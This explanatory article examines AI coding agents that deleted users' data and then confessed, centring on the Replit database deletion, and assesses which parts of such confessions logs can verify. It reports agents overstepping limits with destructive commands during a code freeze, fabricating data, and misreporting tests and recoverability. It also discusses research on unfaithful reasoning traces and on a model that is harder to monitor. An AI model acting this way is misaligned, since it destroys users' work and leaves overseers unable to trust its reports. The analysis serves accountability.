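# AI agents that confess after destructive actions: what the confessions show and who answers for the damage

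## The Replit deletion and the parts of an agent's confession

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files or systems as well as write text. Programmers use agents to build and repair software. People with little programming background now use them too, describing an app in ordinary language and leaving the code to the model, a practice called vibe coding. Some agents have deleted databases or files that their users needed and then, when asked what had happened, written long admissions of guilt. Here, "confession" means an agent's statement that it caused damage and was at fault.

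In the best-known case, from July 2025, an agent from Replit, which runs a browser-based platform for building apps, deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software entrepreneurs. The agent then wrote that it had "panicked" and that the loss was "a catastrophic failure on my part". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts one of the later cases, in which an agent deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS in April 2026. The Replit case is still a good starting point because Lemkin posted so much of the agent's text, and because part of it was found to be false within about a day.

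### From a typed command to a live database

A language model produces only text. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. It supplies the model's instructions, runs the commands the model writes and sets its permissions. If the model writes `npm run db:push`, the command at issue in Lemkin's case, the harness treats it as a request to use a tool and passes it to the computer's command line. npm, a program that runs a project's scripts, then starts the script called db:push. By convention that script calls Drizzle, a library that compares the table layout written in the project's code with the tables in the database and alters the tables to match. Drizzle finds the database through a setting, usually named DATABASE_URL, which holds an address and a password. The database accepts the password and carries out the change. The command runs the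 same way whether a person or a model typed it, unless the harness requires someone's approval first.

Whether an agent stops to ask depends on its settings. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can require it to ask before it takes certain actions, but some programmers prefer to let it decide more for itself, partly to save time (Fortune, 2026).

After the command runs, the harness copies its output into the model's context, which is the text the model can read when it writes its next message. The context also holds the user's messages, any standing instructions and the model's earlier replies. When a user asks an agent what went wrong, the agent writes its answer from that text and from whatever it finds by running more commands. A log is a separate record of commands and results that software keeps and the model does not write. If an agent says it ran a certain command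 at a certain time, a log can confirm or refute that, but another message from the same agent can't.

The harm a mistaken command can do depends on which database DATABASE_URL points to. Professional teams usually keep a development database, full of test data, separate from the production database that serves real users. Replit now does this by default. Its current documentation page, *Development and production*, says that the agent's sessions point to the development database, the published app points to another, and the agent cannot modify production data. Lemkin's app had no such division in July 2025. His company's account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, admits that nobody at SaaStr had imagined that the preview and the live app would share a database. Thom later acknowledged on Replit's blog, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated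 Database Migrations on Replit*, that a single shared database was Replit's original design. A command run in a development session therefore acted directly on the live records.

### Lemkin's twelve days

Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that Lemkin started posting about his experiment on 11 July 2025, aiming to have a working app in 30 days. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. His early posts were enthusiastic. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, three and a half days into a project that had already cost him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. Replit's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. The experiment lasted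 twelve days, according to NDTV.

The problems began well before the deletion. Gil writes that by the fourth day the agent had overwritten parts of the app without being asked, generated fake reports and filled the system with people who did not exist. Lemkin later complained that it was covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting the result of a unit test (an automatic check on one small piece of code). In a LinkedIn video, he described one example of the fake data, a database of 4,000 fictional people.

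The 4,000 invented profiles are separate from the records that the agent deleted, which its own text described as real, but some retellings confuse the two. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, says the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion, and SFist gives much the same account. In fact, the agent had started inventing people days before the deletion. Lemkin's often-repeated remark that he had told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS" also appears in different contexts. The Register's report places it directly after the mention of the fictional people, while in SaaStr's account the eleven warnings concern the code freeze.

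A code freeze is a period during which nobody may change the software. Lemkin declared his in writing. The project contained a file of standing instructions called replit.md, and Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reproduces two of its rules as the agent later quoted them. One was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and the other was to show all proposed changes before making them. These were written instructions to the model, and as far as anyone has shown, nothing in the harness blocked a command that contradicted them. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit offer no way to enforce a freeze. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted that.

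The deletion seems to have happened late on 17 July. Lemkin's "Day 9" post of 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* preserves, puts it at the end of the previous day, after he and the agent had rewritten the app's main pages. The agent first told him that the system had worked at his last login, that the database now appeared empty, and that something, which it did not identify, must have cleared the data in between. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin as asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and repeated most of his sentence back to him.

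PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces the agent's long account, which includes a bulleted list headed "how this happened" and then a section on "the sequence that destroyed everything" that gave the losses as 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. In a further section, the agent said that the catastrophe was worse than it had first thought, that business operations were "completely down" and that all personal data was permanently lost. Lemkin, who had got the agent to write an apology email the day before, asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a scale of 100, and it gave 95.

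Lemkin also asked the agent whether he could get the data back. By his summary, it said he could not, because rollback did not cover databases and it had "destroyed all database versions" anyway. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin said in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* dates to 18 July and The Register to 19 July.

Two months earlier, in release notes of 16 May, Replit (2025) had announced a "time travel" tool for going back through a project's history. Neon, the firm whose databases Replit used, explained that it kept the history of changes, typically for up to seven days, and that Replit could restore a database to any point in that period. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Even so, people kept repeating the agent's false statement after it had been refuted. Hackaday told its readers on 23 July that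 Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, and the OECD entry still refers to permanent data loss.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said he contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday 18 July, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. On 20 July he wrote publicly that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." His staff had worked through the weekend and begun to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit would also add staging environments (test copies of the live system) and, in response to the complaints about the freeze, a chat-only mode in which users could plan without risk to their code. He pointed out that backups already allowed a one-click restore of an entire project. He also wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal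 docs", which Replit was fixing, as TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports. Replit would refund Lemkin and conduct a postmortem to determine what failed and why. Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements" and went on using the product.

### Screenshots and a missing postmortem

Almost everything known about the confession comes from images that Lemkin posted on X. At the time, The Register said they "appear to be" Replit messages, and TechTarget described "what appeared to be screenshots". The Stack added that Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events. The name of the command, the line about panic, the score of 95 and the agent's wording of the freeze rules all come from those images or from Lemkin's descriptions of them. The images are probably genuine, since Masad replied to the posts and does not seem to have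 disputed them, though he would have had reason to if they were fake. But they are excerpts, and in most cases they don't show which question prompted which line.

Masad's posts are the only confirmation from someone who could inspect Replit's own records. He wrote that the company's agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database. He did not specify the command, the time or the number of records deleted.

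The figures of 1,206 and 1,196 therefore came from the agent. Tom's Hardware attributes them to the agent's admission, while Fortune's July 2025 report and SaaStr state much the same numbers as fact. Counting the rows in a database returns an exact number, so "1,196+" looks more like a figure the agent picked up from earlier text in its context than the result of a count. Lemkin may have counted the records after the rollback, but SaaStr's later account repeats the agent's figure, including the plus sign.

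Other details are less clear-cut than the headlines suggest. NDTV reported the loss of a "code base", but Lemkin and Masad both wrote about a database. The Stack remarked that "production" overstates the status of a project that Lemkin had put together in days to see what Replit could do.

A postmortem would have cleared much of this up. Masad promised one "to determine exactly what happened", but Replit does not appear to have published it. The closest thing is Replit's blog post *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which presents checkpoints, rollback and the split between databases as new safety features but shows little sign of an inquiry into causes. Another post introduced the separate databases as a beta for new apps, and Brewster and Chávez, in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, later described the system that makes an agent's changes reversible. Fast Company ran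 an exclusive interview with Masad under a headline that promised what really happened. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes its opening, which denies that this was a catastrophic software failure and credits Replit with recovering the data, though Fortune credits Lemkin, working manually. The interview is a poor substitute for a technical report, and no log of the session is public, so the only detailed account of how the deletion happened is the agent's own.

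### Five kinds of statement

In that account, the agent described what it did, described the damage and whether anyone could undo it, gave a reason for acting, named a rule it had broken, and accepted the blame. These five kinds of statement need separate tests, because evidence that would settle one would not settle the others. The wording in the table comes from the transcripts in PC Gamer and in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*.

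| Kind of statement | The Replit agent's wording | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "I deleted the entire database without permission" | The log of commands and the database's own records, with times |
| Damage | "I destroyed months of your work in seconds" | A count of what is missing, and an attempt to restore it |
| Motive | "I panicked instead of thinking" | Evidence about the model's internal processing, or repeated runs under altered conditions |
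| Rule broken | "I violated the explicit directive in replit.md" | The file as it stood that day, and a check that the model had it in context |
| Blame | "This was a catastrophic failure on my part" | An inquiry into every decision that made the deletion possible, and a view on who can bear blame |

The agent's statement "I panicked and ran database commands without permission" combines a motive, an act and a breach of a rule. A reader who learns that the act was real will tend to accept the panic too, but there is no good reason to. In the same conversation and with the same confidence, the agent said that it had deleted the database, which Masad confirmed, and that a rollback was impossible, which was false.

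Masad's post establishes that the agent deleted live data, but not how. In the passage that 80 Level quotes, the agent wrote that it ran `npm run db:push` because it panicked when the database appeared empty, and that it thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". By this account, the database already appeared empty before the agent ran the command that supposedly emptied it. And if Drizzle found no difference between the code and the tables, a push should ordinarily have changed nothing. Perhaps an earlier command did the damage, or perhaps the first query failed or looked in the wrong place and the push then did what the agent described. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, and would have found that "it was wrong". He may have meant only that the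 data was recoverable. A timestamped log would probably resolve the question quickly.

The agent's statements about damage were the least accurate. It referred to "months of your work", but the project was about nine days old, unless the agent was counting time someone had spent collecting the contacts, which nobody has documented. Someone can measure the size of a loss by comparing the database with an earlier copy, but the sure way to find out whether the loss is permanent is to try the restore, as Lemkin did. The score of 95 is partly a statement about damage and partly one about blame. Lemkin supplied the scale and the agent gave a number, which no observation could have shown should be 80 instead.

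Of the five, the breach of the rule is the easiest to verify, since Lemkin had the file and could read it. Someone would still have to establish that the instruction was in the model's context when it wrote the command, and that it covered database commands as well as code edits. The phrase "without explicit permission" suggests that it covered both. The agent also wrote that Lemkin had told it always to ask permission, "And I ignored all of it." The file and the command can show that the agent broke the rule, but saying that it ignored the rule is, like saying that it panicked, a claim about what went on inside the model.

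No log would record the panic itself. The agent's other reason was a reassuring message from Drizzle. A log could show whether Drizzle printed that message before the push, but not that the message influenced what the model did next.

Blame is a separate question, because people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about who was at fault. The agent blamed itself. Masad wrote that such a deletion should never be possible, which pointed to the platform that had allowed it. SaaStr called the shared database the biggest issue, ahead of the agent's conduct, and briefly asked whether its own assumptions about that database had been at fault. These three positions are compatible, but the confession contains only the first.

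## What an agent can know about the damage it did

What the agent did, how much it destroyed and whether the data can be recovered are factual questions, whereas people can argue about blame indefinitely. An agent answers the factual questions mostly from the text in its context, which provides good evidence for some answers and none for others.

### Inside and outside the context

After Claude Code deleted most of one user's Mac, the user showed Claude the log, and Claude picked out the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (quoted in Willison, 2025). `rm -rf` deletes whatever is listed after it, including the contents of folders, without asking for confirmation. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` means the user's entire home directory. Claude attributed the command to "the Claude Code instance", so it was apparently answering in a separate conversation and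 identified the command from the log alone.

An agent that explains a deletion it carried out does much the same thing with the commands and outputs in its context. Having them at hand is convenient, but it gives the agent no better access to facts of this kind than any other careful reader has.

Asking an agent what happened does have some value as a convenience. A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, argued that some coding tools never show the user the raw context, and that others often show so much of it that a model can search it much faster than a person can. But an agent can report its context faithfully and still be wrong, because the context itself can be faulty. The same commenter described one tool that did not show the model that a command had failed, another that cut the output so short that it was useless, and an editor that left out a file the user had told it to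 send.

Backups are the plainest example of a fact outside the agent's context. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user describes approving a fix and then losing about 128 GB from the main drive. The agent explained that it had tried to delete a leftover build folder with `rmdir /s /q`, which bypasses the Recycle Bin, and that bad quoting had split the path. A log could confirm these details. The agent also said it could not restore the files, which was presumably true, but the user had backups. An agent's inability to restore files doesn't mean that nobody can, yet Replit's agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

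Permissions are often outside the context too. An agent may learn of a limit only when a command fails with an error message. The harness can also change things without leaving a trace in the text the model reads. An agent can look some of this up by listing a folder, opening a settings file or checking a project's history in Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code. The results then enter its context, so a reader of the log can see whether the agent checked a fact before asserting it.

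Text can also drop out of the context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long coding session, which includes every opened file and every command's output, may exceed the limit. The harness then shortens the session by discarding the oldest messages or by having a model write a summary to continue from, which programmers call compaction. *Some "Objective Facts" About Gemini CLI*, a satirical post on Google's developer forum, jokes that Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex write "an elegant memo" at this point, while Google's Gemini CLI leaves the AI asking what year it is. Satire is poor evidence about any particular product, but shortening long sessions is common.

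After compaction, the exact wording of an early command may remain only in the log. The agent's account is then based on a summary that a model wrote before anyone knew there had been an accident. If the summary wrongly records that the agent made a backup folder, nothing left in the context will show the error. Another commenter in the thread on frontpage described a smaller case, in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, mangled a file and said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but no longer had enough of the original in context to do so.

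### 614 junctions and a cleanup script

In September 2026 Claude Code sent a developer a message that began, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The wording suggests that the agent found the damage itself and reported it before anyone asked. Lemkin, by contrast, had already accused the Replit agent in his question to it.

The developer wanted the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the instructions were to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the project's script for this, build_mirror.py, could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own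 cleanup script.

The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folder entries that look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. A correct deletion removes only the pointer. But a program that empties a folder by opening each subfolder can follow the junction to its target and delete the files there.

One of the two reports says that the agent did not recognise the junctions as pointers. The other says that the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. The second version is more specific and describes an easy mistake. Suppose the script listed every folder it could reach and then skipped the ones that Windows marks as junctions. A folder on the far side of a junction is an ordinary folder in the live project and has no such mark, so the script would delete it.

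The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, more than 500 a second. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, which leaves 48,218 live files lost. The reports disagree about what the 7,332 files were. TechRadar first described "around 7,300" files that the script was supposed to delete anyway, but its other article says they were files successfully copied from the old mirror. The subtraction is valid only under the first description, because copying files would not reduce the number of live files deleted.

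These figures look like the output of a count, unlike Replit's "1,196+". But 48,218 is a derived number, and it is right only if the mirror held exactly 7,332 files of its own and every other file the script deleted was live. It could be checked against a list of the project's files from before the accident, but neither report mentions one. Both reports also rely on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

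The damage extended to the project's Git records. Git keeps an index, which lists the tracked files, and an object store, which holds their contents. Of these, only the index survived, so Git could still list thousands of files but could not restore them. An agent can confirm this with a few Git commands, so a statement that the local repository could not restore the files would have been well founded. TechRadar wrote that there was no way to recover the files at all, which is much harder to know. Some people on Reddit suggested file-recovery software or Windows's shadow copies, which are snapshots of a drive, and neither report says whether the developer tried them. The script could not have reached a remote copy on a service such as GitHub, but the developer admitted to not using one properly.

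### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

There are two accounts of how Gemini CLI lost Anuraag Gupta's files, and a language model helped produce both. In a report excerpted on Slashdot, Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, called himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July 2025, a few days after Lemkin's.

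Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its files into a new folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly replied that it could not rename its current folder. It then ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, and `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file and the two dots mean one level up, so the new folder should have appeared on the desktop next to the old one, but Gupta couldn't find it.

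In his own reconstruction, which WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises, the `mkdir` command failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. When the destination of a move does not exist, Windows renames the file to the destination's name. The first file therefore became a file called "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file took the same name and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left. A single directory listing would have shown the agent that the folder did not exist, but it never did this kind of read-after-write check.

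After several failed searches, the agent told Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically", that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently", and that it had misread the later moves as successful. It agreed with Gupta about the folder, where "likely" was a sensible hedge, but not about what happened to the files. It said that the moves had sent them "to an unknown location", whereas Gupta concluded that the files had overwritten one another.

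That difference matters for recovery, because files in an unknown location still exist. The agent also wrote that the security limits of its environment prevented it from searching outside the project folder. The files should have been in the folder above, which, by its own account, it could not search. It described this limit accurately but still called the failure "irreversible", which nothing it had seen supported.

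Gupta's version has weaknesses too. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command-line tools and that AI had helped him with the analysis. In the thread on frontpage, several readers disputed the overwriting. One said that moving many files to a missing destination stops with an error. Another, contradicting the first, said that Windows creates the folder. A third pointed out that overwriting would have left a single file with the folder's name on the desktop, and that the command output showed no such file. This reader also noted that `move *` moves loose files and leaves subfolders behind, which would explain why the agent unexpectedly found folders still there and began moving them one at a time.

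A few readers suspected the sandbox, which restricts Gemini CLI to its project folder. It may have blocked `mkdir` or interfered with moves out of the project. If so, the cause lay in the harness, and the agent could have known that only if the harness had reported it. The thread did not settle the question. The AI Incident Database links to what it calls the "full powershell conversation", so someone could rerun the same commands with the same version of the tool and see where the files go. Until then, the agent's "unknown location" is at least as defensible as the more detailed account that news reports now give instead.

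### A switch of models during a safety test

In August 2026, developer Sebastien Guillemot lost about 700 GB of data in a test of a safeguard against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* explains that his agents kept leaving junk in /tmp, the directory for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clear it out afterwards. Fable proposed checking which agents were still running before deleting anything, and Guillemot complained that the code was far too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for flaws. Anthropic's harness then flagged the script as risky and downgraded the session, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

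Opus 4.8 ran the safety test, which compared the deletion command's targets with /tmp and the home directory and correctly identified them as dangerous. The cleanup step that followed was meant to remove whatever the test had left behind, but it used the same variable name as the test, and the variable presumably still held the path of the home directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late to prevent the loss.

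The reused variable appears in the text of the test, which is in the agent's context, so any competent reader, including the agent, could find it afterwards. The change of model is harder to detect. A model that takes over mid-session receives the earlier messages as part of its context, but unless the harness adds a note, it has little way of telling that a different model wrote them. Tom's Hardware does not report whether there was a note, and it quotes no confession. If the agent had confessed to reusing a variable, that would have been accurate, but it might still have left out that Anthropic's software had switched models during the session.

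Tom's Hardware thinks the switch likely contributed, because Fable 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 on coding tasks and might have caught the clash of names. That is a reasonable guess, but better programmers make this mistake too, and one session can't show what Fable 5 would have done. Measuring the switch's effect would require running the same task many times with and without it. An agent could not have worked out that effect by rereading its context, even if it had been told about the downgrade.

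### Finding the decisive error in a full log

An agent with a complete and accurate log still has to work out which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how well models do this. They gathered failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together to answer questions, for instance by browsing the web or reading files. Three human experts marked the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each of 184 failures.

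The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ ends in failure and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, and let the later steps adjust accordingly. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

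Confessions tend to focus on the destructive command, but the decisive error often came earlier. If Gupta's reconstruction is right, the files were still safe when `mkdir` failed, and a check then would have saved them. In the stock-options project, the earliest decisive error might be the flawed test for junctions or the earlier choice to write a new cleanup script at all. The answer depends on which action one considers correct at each point, which can't be determined from a log.

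Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the error. Averaged over all the test settings, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while a different method was best for naming the step and was right 14.2% of the time. The table gives the results for one setting, a hand-built system where the model was not given the correct answer to the original question.

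| Method (hand-built system, answer withheld) | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log at once helped the model identify which agent had gone wrong, but it was slightly worse than guessing at finding the step where the mistake happened. If answers within five steps of the true one counted as correct, this method's accuracy rose to 43.1% on the hand-built system. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

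People also found the work hard. The three experts spent a total of about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations before they discussed them.

The percentages should not be applied directly to a confession written in 2026. GPT-4o is an old model, as are the two reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues also tried, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Of those two, o1 found the exact step more often than GPT-4o, reaching 13.8% at best on the hand-built system. Newer models probably do better. The tasks differ too, since a poor choice of web page in a long search is much harder to spot than a stray `~/` at the end of a deletion command. The effect of length seems more likely to carry over. An agent that deletes something in its fifth command is in a better position to explain it than one that has been working for hours, even before any compaction.

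### Which claims need an outside check

When an agent quotes a command it ran or an error message it says it received, the quotation deserves provisional trust, particularly in a short session. The text is normally still in the agent's context, and a reader can check it against the log in a minute. A count deserves the same trust if the log shows that the agent counted. If the log shows no count, the source of the number is unknown.

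An agent's claim that it deleted only one folder, or that everything else is intact, is weaker because the agent may never have looked at the other files. In the stock-options project, the script reached live files through folders that appeared to belong to the mirror, so inspecting the mirror alone would have missed most of the loss. Checking such a claim requires a file list or backup from before the accident. Where permissions, a sandbox or a change of model could have contributed to the failure, the agent's explanation of how it began also needs to be checked against the harness's records.

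An agent's claim that data is permanently lost can't be trusted until someone has tried to recover it. Guillemot had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his files from Git, the package manager Nix and his agents' session logs. Mistakes about whether data is recoverable also do the most harm. A user who wrongly believes an agent about a command can correct the error later, but one who wrongly believes that files are lost may keep using the disk, and new data can overwrite deleted files that recovery software would have found.

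## Explanations of motive such as "I panicked"

When the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked, it gave a cause for its own behaviour that no log could confirm. There is a strong argument that explanations of this kind are worthless:

1. The explanation is new text, which the model writes after the event because someone has asked for it.
2. The process that led to the action is not written in the context, which holds only the command and its result.
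3. The model has no other reliable access to that process.
4. The explanation therefore contains nothing that an outside reader of the same text could not have inferred.

Such explanations can still sound convincing. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can write similar descriptions whether or not these match what happens inside them. Researchers use the term confabulation for a plausible explanation that has no grounding but isn't meant to deceive.

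Most of the argument is sound. But some models write down their reasoning before they act, and recent experiments suggest that models have a little access to their own workings. Both points weaken the argument, though neither gives much support to "I panicked" as an explanation.

### What carries over from the action to the explanation

A language model writes its explanation of a command as new text, word by word, rather than looking up reasons it stored when it ran the command. But it can use slightly more than the words in its context. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every position, and it can draw on the activations from earlier positions when it writes something new. Some trace of the computation behind a command may therefore still be available when the model explains that command.

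The remnant is lost if the harness has replaced the early part of the session with a summary. It is also lost if the harness has switched models, as happened during Guillemot's safety test, because the new model computes its own activations from the previous model's text. In either case, the explanation is an outsider's guess written in the first person.

### Reasoning written before the action

Many current models write a reasoning trace, text addressed to themselves, before they act or answer. If the harness keeps the trace, the context includes some record of how the action came about, written before anyone complained. If the Replit agent had written, just before the command, that the database was empty and that it had to fix this at once, that would be much better evidence of something like panic than the word "panicked" in a later confession. Nobody outside Replit can check whether the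 agent wrote anything like that.

However, a trace can leave out something that influenced the model's answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

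Young then tried six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. That is discouraging for anyone reading an agent's trace, because most of what an agent does in a long coding session follows from something it has already done.

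A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the trace with the answer that the user sees. Young took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader would have found the hint in about a third of the cases from the answers alone, and in 88% with the traces as well. A confession is like those answers, because the model writes it for the user. If the harness kept a trace from before the deletion, an investigator should read that first.

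Counting words is a crude method because a trace that mentions a professor's opinion only to dismiss it would still count as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Counting words may also understate faithfulness, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but unfaithful traces also occur outside quizzes with planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found them when they examined how models responded to ordinary users' prompts.

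The contents of a trace are better evidence than its omissions. If an agent writes that it will delete an old build folder to free space and then issues the command, the trace is a reasonable guide to what the agent was trying to do. But a warning from the user may have affected the command even if the trace doesn't mention it.

Traces may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack reports that the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial".

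OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. So a trace from an ordinary Astra session isn't necessarily misleading. It is weaker evidence after an accident, though, because that is when people look for incriminating information.

Astra has a looped design, which lets it run text through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will copy the technique and extend it until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. If that happens, it will be harder to dispute the claim that the context holds no record of the process.

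### How much a model can report about its own workings

Even without a trace, a model might be able to report directly on its own processing. Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. If an agent had such access to the causes of its commands, its account of them would deserve more attention than anyone else's guess.

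There is good evidence that models often lack insight into their own processing. Lindsey cites earlier work, by himself and colleagues, which found that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. A model explaining how it added two numbers may describe carrying the one because people explain addition that way, even if it computed the sum differently.

A dispute about temperature shows how easily this kind of mistake can pass for introspection. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, which looked like knowledge of an internal setting. When later researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, because it was judging by the sentence's style. *Privileged Self-Access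 Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than another model did.

The Replit agent may have produced the word "panicked" in much the same way. By the time Lemkin asked his question, the conversation included signs that the database was empty, a rule in capital letters and an accusation. Many readers would guess that whoever ran the command had panicked.

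Lindsey's experiments are the best evidence that models still have some access to their internal states. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything.

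In the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, before the concept had appeared in its own text. Opus 4 performed similarly. Neither model reported a planted concept in 100 trials without one, so lucky guessing can't explain the result. The experiment is especially relevant here because Opus 4 was one of the two models behind Replit's agent.

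Still, the model failed four times out of five, even though the prompt had told it exactly what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the planted concept. Asking an agent why it deleted a database is similar, and perhaps harder for the agent to answer accurately, because the relevant computation took place several messages earlier. Lindsey also warns that even a correct report may include invented details. In one trial the model called the planted thought "overly intense", and the experiment could not confirm that description.

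Another of his experiments tested how a model decides whether an output was its own doing. He showed it a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the forced reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason, though in the "bread" case the reason was so strained that the model then backed away from it. Inserting the pattern after the reply had no such effect, which suggests that the model based its answer on a trace of what it had been about to say.

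An agent's statement that it did or did not mean to run a command may therefore have some basis, but the reason it gives may not. Lindsey had inserted the word "bread" himself, yet the model's explanation for the word had nothing to do with him.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

According to this argument, an outside reader could do just as well. Researchers can test this fairly directly by using a second model as the outside reader. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained another on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it was using information the records did not contain.

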